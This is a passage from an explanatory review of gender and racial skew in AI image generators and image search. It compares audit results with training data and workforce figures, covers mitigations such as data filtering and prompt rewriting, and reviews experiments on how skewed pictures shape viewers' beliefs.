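*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found an equal split between men and women across 151 jobs. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert, 2025) found a significant surplus of men in the images DALL·E 3 and FLUX.1 generated for science and technology jobs. Using both the male and female forms of the job title in German prompts reduced the surplus but didn't remove it.

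The lists of jobs explain only part of this disagreement. DALL·E 3 showed 3% women for balanced jobs in one study and 60% for software engineers, a job held mostly by men, in another. Prompt rewriting is a likelier cause. Klassert and colleagues point out that DALL·E 3 automatically rewrites prompts to make them more detailed before it generates an image. Leppälampi and colleagues used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, and Raza and colleagues used it through OpenAI's programming interface. The rewriting may have differed between the two, or OpenAI may have changed it between the studies. If so, "DALL·E 3" refers to a writing model combined with an image model, and an auditor would need to save the rewritten prompts to find out which of them determined the gender.

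Raza and colleagues then added explicit instructions for diversity, which often replaced one lopsided result with another. Grok-2 went from showing no women to showing only women for both chief executives and software engineers. Imagen 4.0 went from 0% to 90% women for software engineers and from 100% to 40% for nurses.

A search engine instructed to show a range of people can mix the pictures on a page. A generator that draws one chief executive at a time can't show a range in a single picture, so it may draw someone who differs from the stereotype every time. Balance would require different instructions for different pictures.

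### BAFIS and the German workforce

Klassert and colleagues generated 21,140 images with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Playground 2.5 and FLUX.1-dev, using English and German prompts. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Playground produced more than 55% men in both languages, while FLUX.1-dev produced more women than men. Across all five models, women made up 14% of the results for English prompts about construction and maintenance jobs, 26% for technical jobs and 72% for healthcare and social services.

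Klassert and colleagues compared results for five occupational sectors with German employment figures for 2024 and found no increase in bias. They contrast this with the amplification Zhou and colleagues reported for the United States. Comparing by sector avoids the worst of the weighting problem, because it doesn't compare one average over all jobs with the whole workforce. But the problem remains within each sector, and Klassert and colleagues could only approximately match their job titles to the official sectors.

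The German results are also doubtful because some prompts used feminine job titles, such as "Buchhalterin" for a female accountant. The description of the data suggests that the German totals include pictures from these prompts, which explicitly asked for a woman. German prompts gave 30% women in construction and maintenance, about twice the English figure. If one fifth of the pictures came from feminine titles and all showed women, the rest would contain only about 12% women, slightly fewer than with English prompts. The feminine titles may therefore partly explain the finding that generators didn't exceed the German workforce's gender imbalance.

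The finding that DALL·E 3 was balanced holds up better. Klassert and colleagues measured how far results were, on average, from an equal gender split, on a scale from 0 to 0.5, and DALL·E 3 scored 0.195. They made only four pictures per prompt, so a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.19 on average by chance. If they calculated the score prompt by prompt, DALL·E 3 did almost as well as a perfectly balanced generator would, and its score doesn't show that its typical job was about 70% one gender. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.381, far more than chance would produce.

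Visitors to a website also voted on which of two models showed less bias, in 459 comparisons. DALL·E 3 ranked best overall on bias and worst on picture quality. It also produced the most ethnically varied faces, with 43% classified as white for English prompts. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share classified as white rose from 68% with English prompts to 97% with German ones.

### Newer models and the missing comparison

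The older Stable Diffusion models can be compared indirectly with Google Images. Gupta and Brown calculated the skew for each of 20 jobs and then averaged the results, which avoids the weighting problem. The average skew for women was −27 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5, −28 in 2.1, −31 in XL and −20 in 3 Medium. The audits of Google Images found skews between −3.5 and −8 points. The job lists and labelling methods differ, but the gap is wide enough that all four models probably showed fewer women than Google.

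Gupta and Brown used OpenAI's newer GPT-image-1 to make 20 pictures for each of five jobs. Women made up 20% of the programmers and 30% of the firefighters, compared with at most 3% and 6% in the Stable Diffusion models' pictures. None of GPT-image-1's construction workers were women. Gupta and Brown chose these five jobs because the older models' results for them were the most stereotyped. A new model tends to look better on jobs selected because the old ones did badly, so this is weak evidence of a general improvement.

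Midjourney still leaned strongly towards men in an October 2026 audit. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* reports 74% men across 67 jobs when the prompt gave no gender. The share was 82% when the prompt named the job and 66% when it described the work instead. Klassert and colleagues also found smaller skews when they described a job without naming it. Official figures exist for eight of the jobs that Midjourney showed as women when the prompt named them. All except newscasters have a higher share of women than the US workforce as a whole.

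Recent models can skew far more by race than by gender. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 on prompts that specified no group, and more than 96% of the people in the 3,200 resulting images were classified as white. The prompts weren't about jobs, so this figure can't be compared with the workforce in any occupation.

The widest audit of models current in late 2026 measured attractiveness instead of counting men and women. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2, Midjourney 8 and FLUX.2, and compared 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs. Twenty-three generators had enough rated pictures to compare, and human raters found the faces from all 23 more attractive than the photographs, by 0.3 to 2.1 points on a seven-point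 scale.

Software may treat some groups differently whatever the source of the picture, a problem that Zhou and colleagues left open. Alvero and colleagues addressed it by running the same scoring programs on photographs and on generated faces. One program rated white faces above Black ones by 0.23 standard units in photographs and by 0.61 in generated pictures. The program's bias in photographs can explain only 0.23 of the 0.61, so most of the gap in generated pictures probably comes from the generators. Subtracting the photograph result in this way would also work for a program that misreads women as men.

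Human ratings were still necessary. According to the software, Midjourney's faces came closer to photographs with each version from 6 to 8, but human raters saw the gap widen from 0.97 to 1.62 points.

None of these audits searched Google for the same jobs. The study of ophthalmologists compared generated pictures with search results, but only for that one profession. *AI, Stock Photography, and Image Banks* compares 600 pictures from two traditional photo agencies, Shutterstock and Getty Images, and two collections of generated pictures, Lexica and Adobe Stock. But its prompts described subjects such as a smiling person in a particular place, not workers. The generated pictures also came from existing collections, so the results depend on what people chose to make and upload and on how each site ranked it.

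Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison, with a long list of jobs, for the image models in use in late 2026. Comparing those models' output with Google's 2020 figures would not be enough, because Google's image results may have changed as much as the generators have.

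## Whether the skew comes from the source pictures or from the system

Kay and colleagues found too few women in their 2013 search results, but they didn't know whether the cause was the pictures on the web or the way Google ranked them. To find out, they would have needed to count the women in every picture Google could have returned for "engineer", not just in the top 100, and outsiders can't see that larger pool.

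Auditors can compare some generators' output with the pictures the generators were trained on. The early versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, were trained on LAION, a public collection of web pictures and their captions. Anyone can look up the captions that mention an engineer, count the women in those pictures and compare the result with what the model generates. Seshadri and colleagues did this for 62 jobs and found that the difference between the training pictures and the generated ones depends heavily on which captions are included.

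### An apparent amplification of 12.57 points

They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, two 2022 models trained on the 2.3 billion LAION pictures with English captions. For each job, they randomly sampled 500 training pictures whose captions contained the job title and compared them with 500 generated pictures for each of four prompt templates. This required 124,000 generated pictures per model across all jobs. The same software labelled both sets. A face detector kept pictures with a single face, and CLIP then assigned a gender if its confidence was at least 90%.

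If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, then:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A positive result means that the generated pictures are further from an equal split than the training pictures. For "engineer", women make up 25% of the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones, which are 25 and 40 points from an equal split, so the amplification is 15 points. The formula fails when the majority gender changes. If women's share rose from 40% to 60%, the amplification would be zero despite a shift of 20 points. Seshadri and colleagues therefore left out jobs that leaned one way in the training pictures and the other way in the generated ones.

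For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average over the remaining jobs and all four templates was 12.57 points, so the model seemed to make the skew in its source pictures considerably worse.

### Why captions say "female mechanic"

The prompts contained no gender words, but 59.5% of the captions contained them. This difference matters mainly because the captions did not mention the gender of men and women equally often. Among the training pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a gender word in the caption, compared with 30% of those showing men.

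The likely reason is that people mention what they find unusual. Someone captioning a picture of a mechanic may write only "mechanic" for a man but add "female" for a woman, because readers wouldn't otherwise expect her. Across jobs, the more women a job's training pictures showed, the smaller the share of captions with a female word tended to be (a correlation of −0.46).

Suppose 100 training pictures of mechanics show 20 women and 80 men. If 68% of the women's captions and 30% of the men's mention gender, about 6 women and 56 men have captions that don't. Women make up 20% of all the mechanics but only 10% of those whose captions don't mention gender. A model that learns these captions accurately will draw a woman for "female mechanic" and usually a man for "mechanic".

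The pictures of engineers follow this pattern. Women make up 40% of the engineers in pictures whose captions mention gender and 10% in the rest. Measured against the pictures whose captions have no gender words, the amplification is |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0.

The same captioning habit may do less harm in a search engine. A picture captioned "female mechanic" can still appear in a search for "mechanic", because the caption contains that word. A generator prompted with "mechanic" alone seems to draw mainly on pictures captioned without a gender. A search engine and a generator with identical source pictures could therefore show different shares of women, even if neither favored men in any other way.

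### Matching the captions to the prompts

Captions also differ from prompts because they often describe clothes, places and activities, and because a job title can have several meanings. LAION's captions for "president" included the heads of a business association and a cricket board, while Stable Diffusion mostly drew national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language program to find the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt. They then combined this selection with the removal of gender words.

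| Training pictures used for comparison | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption with the job title | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points | 7.97 points |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 points | 6.01 points |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 points | 3.59 points |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. How much remained depended on the prompt template. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.11 points remained for "a photo of the face of", which chance could explain. For "a portrait photo of", 8.72 points remained, so some effect of the word "portrait" is still unexplained.

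Seshadri and colleagues also used the training captions themselves as prompts, generating ten pictures from each. The average amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure is misleadingly low, because most of the captions stated a gender and the model followed them 98% of the time. Captions without gender words are a better test of how the model fills in what the text leaves open, and amplification for those was also small, at 2.05 points.

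For these two models, then, the source pictures and their captions explain most of the skew, but the generated pictures are still skewed. When users asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for engineers, 10% of the people it generated were women, regardless of which training captions a researcher chose for the comparison.

The finding suggests a different remedy. Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting training captions to resemble what users type. In the example with 100 mechanics, if captions mentioned men's gender as often as women's, women would make up 20% of the pictures whose captions don't mention gender, up from 10%, without any new pictures.

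Some of the remaining amplification may come from CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses as its text encoder. Researchers could not examine CLIP's training data because OpenAI, which built the model, never published it.

### Amplification of what?

Other studies that report amplification often measure it against real-world figures rather than the source pictures. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, compared Stable Diffusion's images with US labour statistics. In the statistics, 56% of software developers were white, but software classified 99% of the generated ones as white. Women were a slight majority of real flight attendants but 100% of the generated ones.

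These results are consistent with the small amplification relative to LAION. If pictures on the web are more skewed than the workforce, a model that copied them perfectly would also be more skewed than the workforce. Comparing a model's output with the workforce measures the skew from the web and the model together, and only a comparison with the training data can begin to separate the two.

### A test with thousands of social categories

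A later study, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), examined far more of the training data. It used software to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in an earlier LAION collection. The software labeled about 42% as men and 35% as women, and couldn't assign one gender to the rest.

They then took 3,710 words for kinds of people, mostly from the Google Images audit by Guilbeault's team. For each word that appeared often enough, they calculated the share of women in the matching training pictures and in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. They generated pictures for each word until they had 100 usable ones or had made 500 attempts. A straight line based on the training shares explained 64% of the variation between words in the share of women generated by one model and 63% for the other.

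Girrbach and colleagues summarise this, together with similar results for CLIP models, as 60% to 70% of gender bias being predictable from the data. The percentage describes differences between words, such as why "nurse" produces more women than "sailor", not the overall gender balance. If a model shifted every word 20 points from its training share towards men, the straight line would still explain 100% of the variation.

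The unexplained third does not measure bias that the network added, either. The two Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of a later, larger LAION collection, so the labelled data are only a proxy for their training set. The study also pooled captions with and without gender words, the same mixture that had inflated the amplification for engineers. Either problem would weaken the match even if the network copied its data faithfully.

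The labels also show a source for some stereotypes outside ordinary jobs. People who looked Middle Eastern were about three times as common in pictures whose captions contained crime-related words as in the collection overall. Bianchi and colleagues had found that Stable Diffusion generated people with brown faces, dark hair and beards for the prompt "a terrorist". But for race in general, Girrbach and colleagues could not link the data to the models' output, because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

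### Newer models with closed data

Both studies tested only 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion. No comparable analysis appears to exist for the leading commercial models of 2026, and outsiders couldn't carry one out because T in the formula is unknown without a list of the training pictures and captions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), for example, describes the training data only as a mixture of material from the public internet, from partner organisations, and from users, trainers and researchers.

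Comparing successive models is a poor way to tell whether the skew comes from the source pictures or from the system. In Gupta and Brown's audit, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed more women than the three older versions, but a comparison with labour statistics can't show whether better pictures, different captions or a new network caused the improvement.

The improvement was also uneven. In jobs historically held by women, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest of the four models, showed 45% men, compared with 65.5% in Stable Diffusion XL. Across all 20 jobs, it showed fewer men than Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, but its average distance from an equal split was almost the same (29.1 points compared with 28.9).

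### Removing pictures before training

A company that controls the training data can run a cleaner experiment by training the same network on two collections and comparing the results. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this while preparing DALL·E 2. With identical settings, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on the full collection and another on a collection without pictures that software had flagged as violent or sexual.

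The model trained on the full collection drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", while the one trained on the filtered collection drew almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of the word "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the web shows women more often in sexualised pictures, and that the filtering software might treat pictures of women differently.

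These reductions would move an even split between the two words only to about 48% "woman" and 52% "man". That shift is far too small to explain the near disappearance of female chief executives, unless the filter removed many more women from some subjects than from others. OpenAI published no counts for "a ceo", so the size of any such imbalance is uncertain. The experiment is still good evidence that changing the data alone can alter the skew.

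Reducing one kind of bias can worsen another. Kay's team found sexualised caricatures among Google's image results for female construction workers. Filtering such pictures out of a training set improves how women appear, but it can also leave the model with fewer pictures of women to learn from.

To correct for the filter, OpenAI trained a small classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the full or the filtered collection, and gave each remaining picture a weight:

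weight = probability of full collection / probability of filtered collection

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the full collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts four times in training to make up for similar pictures that the filter removed. The weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1%. But the method only restores the balance of the unfiltered collection, and a model trained on that collection already produced mostly men for "a ceo".

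OpenAI later loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures for DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones for the worst material, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). One aim was to reduce the model's bias against generating women.

Removing duplicates from the training pictures may also change the skew. OpenAI discarded almost a quarter of DALL·E 2's training pictures as near-duplicates, mainly to stop the model from copying pictures it was trained on. A stock photograph of a male engineer that appeared on a hundred websites would then count once or a few times instead of a hundred. OpenAI reported the effect on copying and picture quality but not on gender, so the direction of any change is unknown.

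### Changing the request

A company can also change a model's input without changing the model. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (2022), OpenAI announced a technique, applied in the system around the model, for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". With the technique, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

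The twelvefold rise is hard to interpret without a starting point, because a rise from 1% to 12% of users and one from 8% to 96% would both be twelvefold. Bianchi and colleagues argue that DALL·E's safeguards did not stop it from producing stereotypes. They rely mostly on striking examples, which can show that the safeguards sometimes failed but not how often.

OpenAI described the prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3 in much more detail, and it partly served the same purpose. Early testers had got images of mainly white, young and female people, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT, which rewrites the prompts, to describe more varied people. A request for "a portrait of a veterinarian" could then become several prompts, each describing a different veterinarian.

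OpenAI scored several versions of this system on how closely the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. The new instructions raised the score only from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step raised it to 75.3 with GPT-4 and 77.1 with a specially trained smaller model. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because the extra step made the system slower and more complex. The scores have no meaning on their own, but they show that OpenAI could have made the prompts more varied at launch and chose not to.

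Rewriting causes its own errors. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human traits to things that weren't human. A fixed instruction to be diverse can also overcorrect, as Raza and colleagues found when they tested five generators. They warn that such instructions can give a false impression of control and suggest combining them with more balanced training data.

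*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a more explicit approach, in which the operator declares a target and the system adjusts the prompts to meet it without retraining the model. Without adjustment, the prompt "a friendly person" produced mostly pictures of women, and an equal target made the pictures more mixed. Declaring a target at least lets outsiders check whether the system meets it.

### What companies report about their own models

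Developers have sometimes published their own measurements. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025. This model is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise from a whole picture. OpenAI compared the model with DALL·E 3 on prompts for pictures of one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person".

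| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 pictures | 35% | 46% |
| People classified as white | 90% | 67% |
| People classified as Black | 0% | 19% |

The newer model did better on every line, but the second line shows a problem that the first one hides. Fully 54% of the prompts gave only one gender. If every prompt had produced 79% men, the chance of getting 20 men in a row would have been under 1% (0.79²⁰), and nearly every prompt would have given both genders. The model's typical prompt must therefore have been far more lopsided than the 79% average suggests.

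*Imagen 3* (2024) shows the same difference between the average and individual prompts in Google's models. Between Imagen 2 and Imagen 3, the overall share of men fell only from 67.3% to 62.5%. The share of prompts that gave a single gender fell from 50% to 15.48%, so most of the change happened within prompts.

OpenAI's figures for DALL·E 3 are also hard to reconcile. In 2023 it said the people the model generated by default were mainly female, but in 2025 it reported 86% men. The 2023 description drew on requests from early testers, while the 2025 test used prompts that included occupations. OpenAI had also changed the rewriting instructions in between. Either difference could explain the reversal, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which one did.

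OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to add more diverse examples to post-training. Its next detailed reports don't show whether this worked, because they contain no figures on gender or race. Those reports, the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and the September card for Images 2.5, mainly cover how often the systems block sexual, violent or otherwise prohibited pictures.

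Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists data filtering, several kinds of tuning and product-level filters, but again gives no shares for men, women or racial groups. The companies may measure these shares internally, but outsiders have less to check in these cards than they had in the 2025 addendum.

### How this differs from re-ranking

Search engines have fewer options. They can reorder existing pictures for one query without affecting anything else. Because the engine has the whole page before the user sees it, it could count the pictures of women on it and move some of them up.

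However, the supply of pictures limits how well an engine can balance its results. If an engine has 1,000 suitable pictures of construction workers and 50 show women, a balanced page of 100 would use all 50, including any caricatures. Avoiding the caricatures would require someone to publish better pictures. In 2014, Getty Images and LeanIn.org, an organisation that promotes women's careers, announced an effort to provide better stock photographs. Kay and colleagues mention this effort as background to their audit.

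A generator can make new pictures as needed, so it could produce 50 different female construction workers. But changing its training can affect every prompt, including those nobody tested. Prompt rewriting is closer to re-ranking, because a company can change it quickly and limit it to certain requests, though the company must still decide who will appear before the picture is made.

Re-ranking also leaves each photograph unchanged, whereas rewriting a prompt can change what the user asked for and so allow errors like Gemini's historical pictures.

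### Auditing a model or auditing a product

An audit of a model examines the images that the trained network produces for a given prompt and settings. Gupta and Brown did this when they ran Stable Diffusion on their own computer. An audit of a product examines what a customer receives after the company has rewritten the prompt, run the network and blocked some of the images. The two audits can produce different findings even when the network is the same.

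OpenAI noted in 2023 that its outside testers used DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API, which sometimes had different safeguards and could produce different results. This supports prompt rewriting as an explanation for the conflicting audits of DALL·E 3, but it doesn't prove that rewriting caused any particular difference.

Suppose an auditor asks a product for 100 pictures of a software engineer and saves the rewritten prompts. The rewriter specified a woman in 50 prompts and a man in 30, and left the gender open in 20. If the network followed the instructions and drew women for two of the open prompts, 52% of the pictures showed women, but the network's own default was only 10%. An auditor without the rewritten prompts would report a balanced system, and the balance would disappear if the company switched off the rewriting.

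Both numbers are useful. The 52% describes what customers see, so it matters for judging the product's influence. The 10% is what another company might get if it built its own service on the same network. An audit should state which of the two it measured, along with the date and the interface.

Some recent products search the web before generating an image, which makes the distinction harder to maintain. OpenAI says that the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can use live search data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* compares the model with and without text search, image search and extra reasoning. Switching these on raised its score for factual infographics from 1074 to 1114, but raised its overall preference score only from 1073 to 1079.

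If such a product retrieves search results for "engineer" before generating a picture of one, a skew in the ranking could carry over into the picture. Auditors could test this by running the same prompts with search on and off. None of the occupation audits described so far did this.

### Generated pictures as source material

Generated pictures can in turn influence image search results when people publish them and search engines index them. The available measurements come from social media. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined the top 30 results for searches on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. About 25% of the TikTok results and 4.9% of the Instagram results contained synthetic images or video. More than 80% of this material looked photorealistic.

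These figures are approximate. For Spain, the published TikTok counts are 55 synthetic items among 240 results, or 23%, but the published percentage is 26%. The researchers may have left out results they couldn't classify. Some posts also mixed generated and ordinary material, including 60 of the 183 synthetic posts in one round of TikTok searches.

More importantly, TikTok and Instagram search are not web image search, so the 25% can't be assumed to hold for Google Images. No comparable measurement seems to exist for occupation searches on Google or for the training sets of current image models. LAION can't supply one, because the copy that Girrbach's team labelled dates from September 2022, before most of today's generators existed. LAION also distributes links instead of pictures, so even this open collection becomes harder to study as websites remove the pictures.

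Generated images can make a search page more skewed without any change in the ranking method. If women make up 16% of the engineers in ordinary photographs and 4% in generated images, and a quarter of the results are generated, the page will show 13% women (0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 4). An image generator that shows more women than the photographs do would raise the percentage instead.

How generated pictures affect a training set depends on the captions. Women made up 25% of all the pictures of engineers in LAION, but 10% of those with no gender word in the caption. If generated pictures with 10% women and similarly bare captions replaced a random fifth of the collection, women's overall share would fall to 22%. Their share among pictures with bare captions would stay at 10%, so a new model that matched those pictures would generate about as many female engineers as before. Repeated training on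 generated pictures would worsen the default skew only if each model exaggerated the skew in the bare-captioned pictures it learned from. The few points of amplification that Seshadri's team couldn't explain therefore matter more than their size suggests.

Markers in image files could help search engines and dataset builders recognise generated pictures. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5. It also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, because no single marker is reliable enough alone. Pictures from generators that don't add markers would still be hard to identify.

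## What skewed pictures do to the people who see them

Auditors usually measure a skew because they expect it to harm someone. Mucher and colleagues, for example, worry about what their schoolgirl learns from seeing only white male lawyers, and they cite research showing that children understand race and discrimination by the age of seven. Their worry depends on five claims:

1. People see the skewed pictures.
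2. They treat the pictures as information about the world.
3. Their beliefs change as a result.
4. The change lasts.
5. They act on it, for example when they hire someone or choose a career.

Kay and colleagues based a similar argument on cultivation theory, the idea from television research that media portrayals of the world gradually shape viewers' beliefs about it. Experiments with search results have tested this change in beliefs most thoroughly.

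We know less about how often people see such pictures, because few image searches are for bare job titles. Most people probably see pictures of engineers that someone else chose for an article, advert or slide. As Guilbeault and colleagues point out, Google now includes pictures in ordinary text results, so people also see them without searching for images.

### A shift of a few points

In their fourth study, Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of US workers in various jobs were women. Questions about each job's prestige, growth and usual level of education helped to disguise the purpose. Two weeks later, the same people saw a page of search results with a manipulated gender balance, picked one of its pictures for an imagined presentation, and answered the questions again. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. Its regression model predicts the second estimate as follows:

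second estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women on the page

If two people start with the same estimate and one sees a page with 10% women and the other a page with 90%, their second estimates should differ by 0.070 × 80 = 5.6 percentage points (95% range about 2 to 9). Kay and colleagues summarise the effect as a shift of about 7%, which is easy to misread, because a shift of seven points would require replacing a page of only men with a page of only women.

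Real search pages are much less extreme. For an evenly split job, the 6.5-point skew in Google's 2013 results would lower an estimate by about half a point. Even the 16-point skew for "CEO" would change an estimate by about one point.

One reason for the small effect is that people already knew a good deal about the actual workforce shares, which explained about 72% of the variation in their first estimates. This left little room for a page of eight pictures to change those estimates.

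People gave their first estimate two weeks before they saw the pictures, which made that answer harder to remember and repeat. They gave their second estimate immediately after seeing the pictures, so the study can't show whether the shift lasted.

### Wigmakers and gem cutters

Pictures may matter more when people know almost nothing about a job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) used four trades unfamiliar to most Americans: chandler (a candle maker), draper (a cloth merchant), peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). In their main experiment, 130 US participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, looked at a mocked-up page of Google results, and answered again. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose which jobs had a page showing 90% men and which had an even split of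 men and women.

Participants named a woman 58% of the time after seeing the balanced pages and 31% of the time after seeing the mostly male ones. The balanced pages produced most of this gap, raising the figure from about 39%. The mostly male pages caused no clear change because most people had already assumed a man. So for an unfamiliar job, a skewed page may do harm mainly by leaving an existing assumption uncorrected.

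Participants then saw pictures of a male and a female applicant and chose between them. The published test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 64% of the time after seeing balanced pages and 39% after seeing mostly male ones. In a later experiment with 128 people, the pages showed either 10% or 70% women, and the gap in hiring choices was about 33 percentage points.

These gaps are much larger than 5.6 points, but they measure something different. When a question has only two answers, a small change in belief can reverse a person's answer. Someone whose estimate of the share of women among perukers rises from 48% to 52% switches from "a man" to "a woman". If many people start near 50%, a small change in belief can change a large share of the answers.

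Participants may also have guessed the study's purpose, since they saw both kinds of page and answered the same question before and after each one. After seeing a page with equal numbers of men and women, they chose the female applicant nearly two thirds of the time, though the page gave them no reason to prefer her. The women pictured may have stood out because participants expected men, or participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

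Vlasceanu and Amodio see their results as part of a cycle in which an unequal society produces skewed search results, which then encourage unequal decisions. They searched for "person" in the main local language of 52 countries and found more men in the results for countries with greater gender inequality. Inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results between countries. This is a correlation, and their experiments tested only how the pictures affect decisions, and only on Americans.

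### Pictures compared with text

In March 2022, Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 people from a nationally representative US sample run their own searches. Each person rated 22 jobs from a list of 54, including geneticist, poet and bookkeeper. One group searched for each job on Google Images and uploaded a picture, while another searched Google News and uploaded a description. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants used a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male) to show which gender they associated with a job.

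The average strength of these associations, regardless of direction, was 0.06 higher in the picture group than in either of the other groups. Text made no measurable difference. If the slider is roughly translated into a percentage of women, 0.06 equals three percentage points. The paper's example of "model" is atypical because its difference was five times the average effect, with an average rating of −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

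The experiment is good evidence that looking at pictures of workers strengthens gender associations, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of skew, because the researchers didn't vary the gender balance of the pictures. A photograph of a geneticist usually shows gender, which a sentence can leave out, so pictures that matched the workforce exactly might also have strengthened the associations. Participants also chose which pictures to upload, so the strong correlation between their uploads and their ratings (0.79) may partly reflect what they already believed.

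This is also the only one of these experiments that tested participants again later. Participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed more bias than the control group both immediately afterwards and three days later. However, the immediate difference between the picture and text groups could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Guilbeault and colleagues call these results only suggestive, partly because researchers dispute how reliable the test is.

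### Feeling out of place

In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa's team showed people image search results for a job with different shares of women and people of colour, then asked about their impressions of the job and their sense of belonging in it. Both shares affected how people experienced the results, and so did participants' own gender and race.

People can lose their sense of belonging in a field without misjudging who works in it. A woman may know exactly how many engineers are women and still feel out of place after seeing a page of men. If so, even a page that matches the workforce could discourage her, and correcting people's estimates of the share of women wouldn't help.

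### Pictures of nobody

Photographs of female engineers in search results suggest that some women work as engineers. Generated pictures show only what the model tends to produce, so a careful viewer should infer much less about the workforce from them.

People may change their beliefs without seeing real examples. Many television characters are invented, and Kay and colleagues cite a study in which a video game affected how players perceived risks. A sense of belonging may depend even less on whether the people pictured are real, since a pupil who knows that all six lawyers in a set of pictures are invented can still notice that none of them looks like her.

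Many viewers also won't know that a picture is generated. The person who typed the prompt knows, but a colleague who sees it on a slide may not. Evidence on whether people can tell is mixed. In the University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces*, a researcher says "humans can no longer detect AI faces". In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, a 2026 study, participants did better than chance, but they were looking for the difference, which people watching a presentation rarely do.

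Participants in that study also remembered generated faces better than real ones. This could make generated pictures more influential, though remembering a face is different from remembering how many of the faces were men.

### Experiments with generated pictures

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested people who knew that the pictures came from AI. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. The 100 participants repeatedly picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. Some then saw the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while others saw fractals. Everyone then repeated the first task.

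White men's share of choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2% among people who saw the generated pictures and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% in the other group. The difference between the two changes is about seven points (95% range, one to 13). Since only 44% of US financial managers are men, a white man was probably not the best guess. Knowing that the pictures were generated did not prevent an effect, although we can't tell from the experiment whether it made the effect smaller.

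AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024; journal version 2025), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, varied both the pictures and the label in four experiments with US participants. In the gender experiment, participants saw six pictures of accountants, mathematicians or tailors. The skewed sets came from Stable Diffusion XL and showed six men. The balanced sets came from a version adjusted for diversity and showed three men and three women. Participants identified each person's age, gender and race, then estimated what percentage of US workers in that job were men. A separate group gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

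The skewed sets raised the estimates of men and the balanced sets lowered them. The same pattern appeared when participants estimated how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. In the experiment on race in jobs, the balanced sets lowered estimates of the share of white workers, but the all-white sets had no significant effect.

The race result may reflect how far each set was from what people expected. About 78% of US workers are white, so an all-white set is 22 points above the workforce average. The balanced set, with one white person in six (17%), is 61 points below it. AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but an estimate can fall below the true figure. Labelling the gender and race of all six people also drew attention to the subject of the final question.

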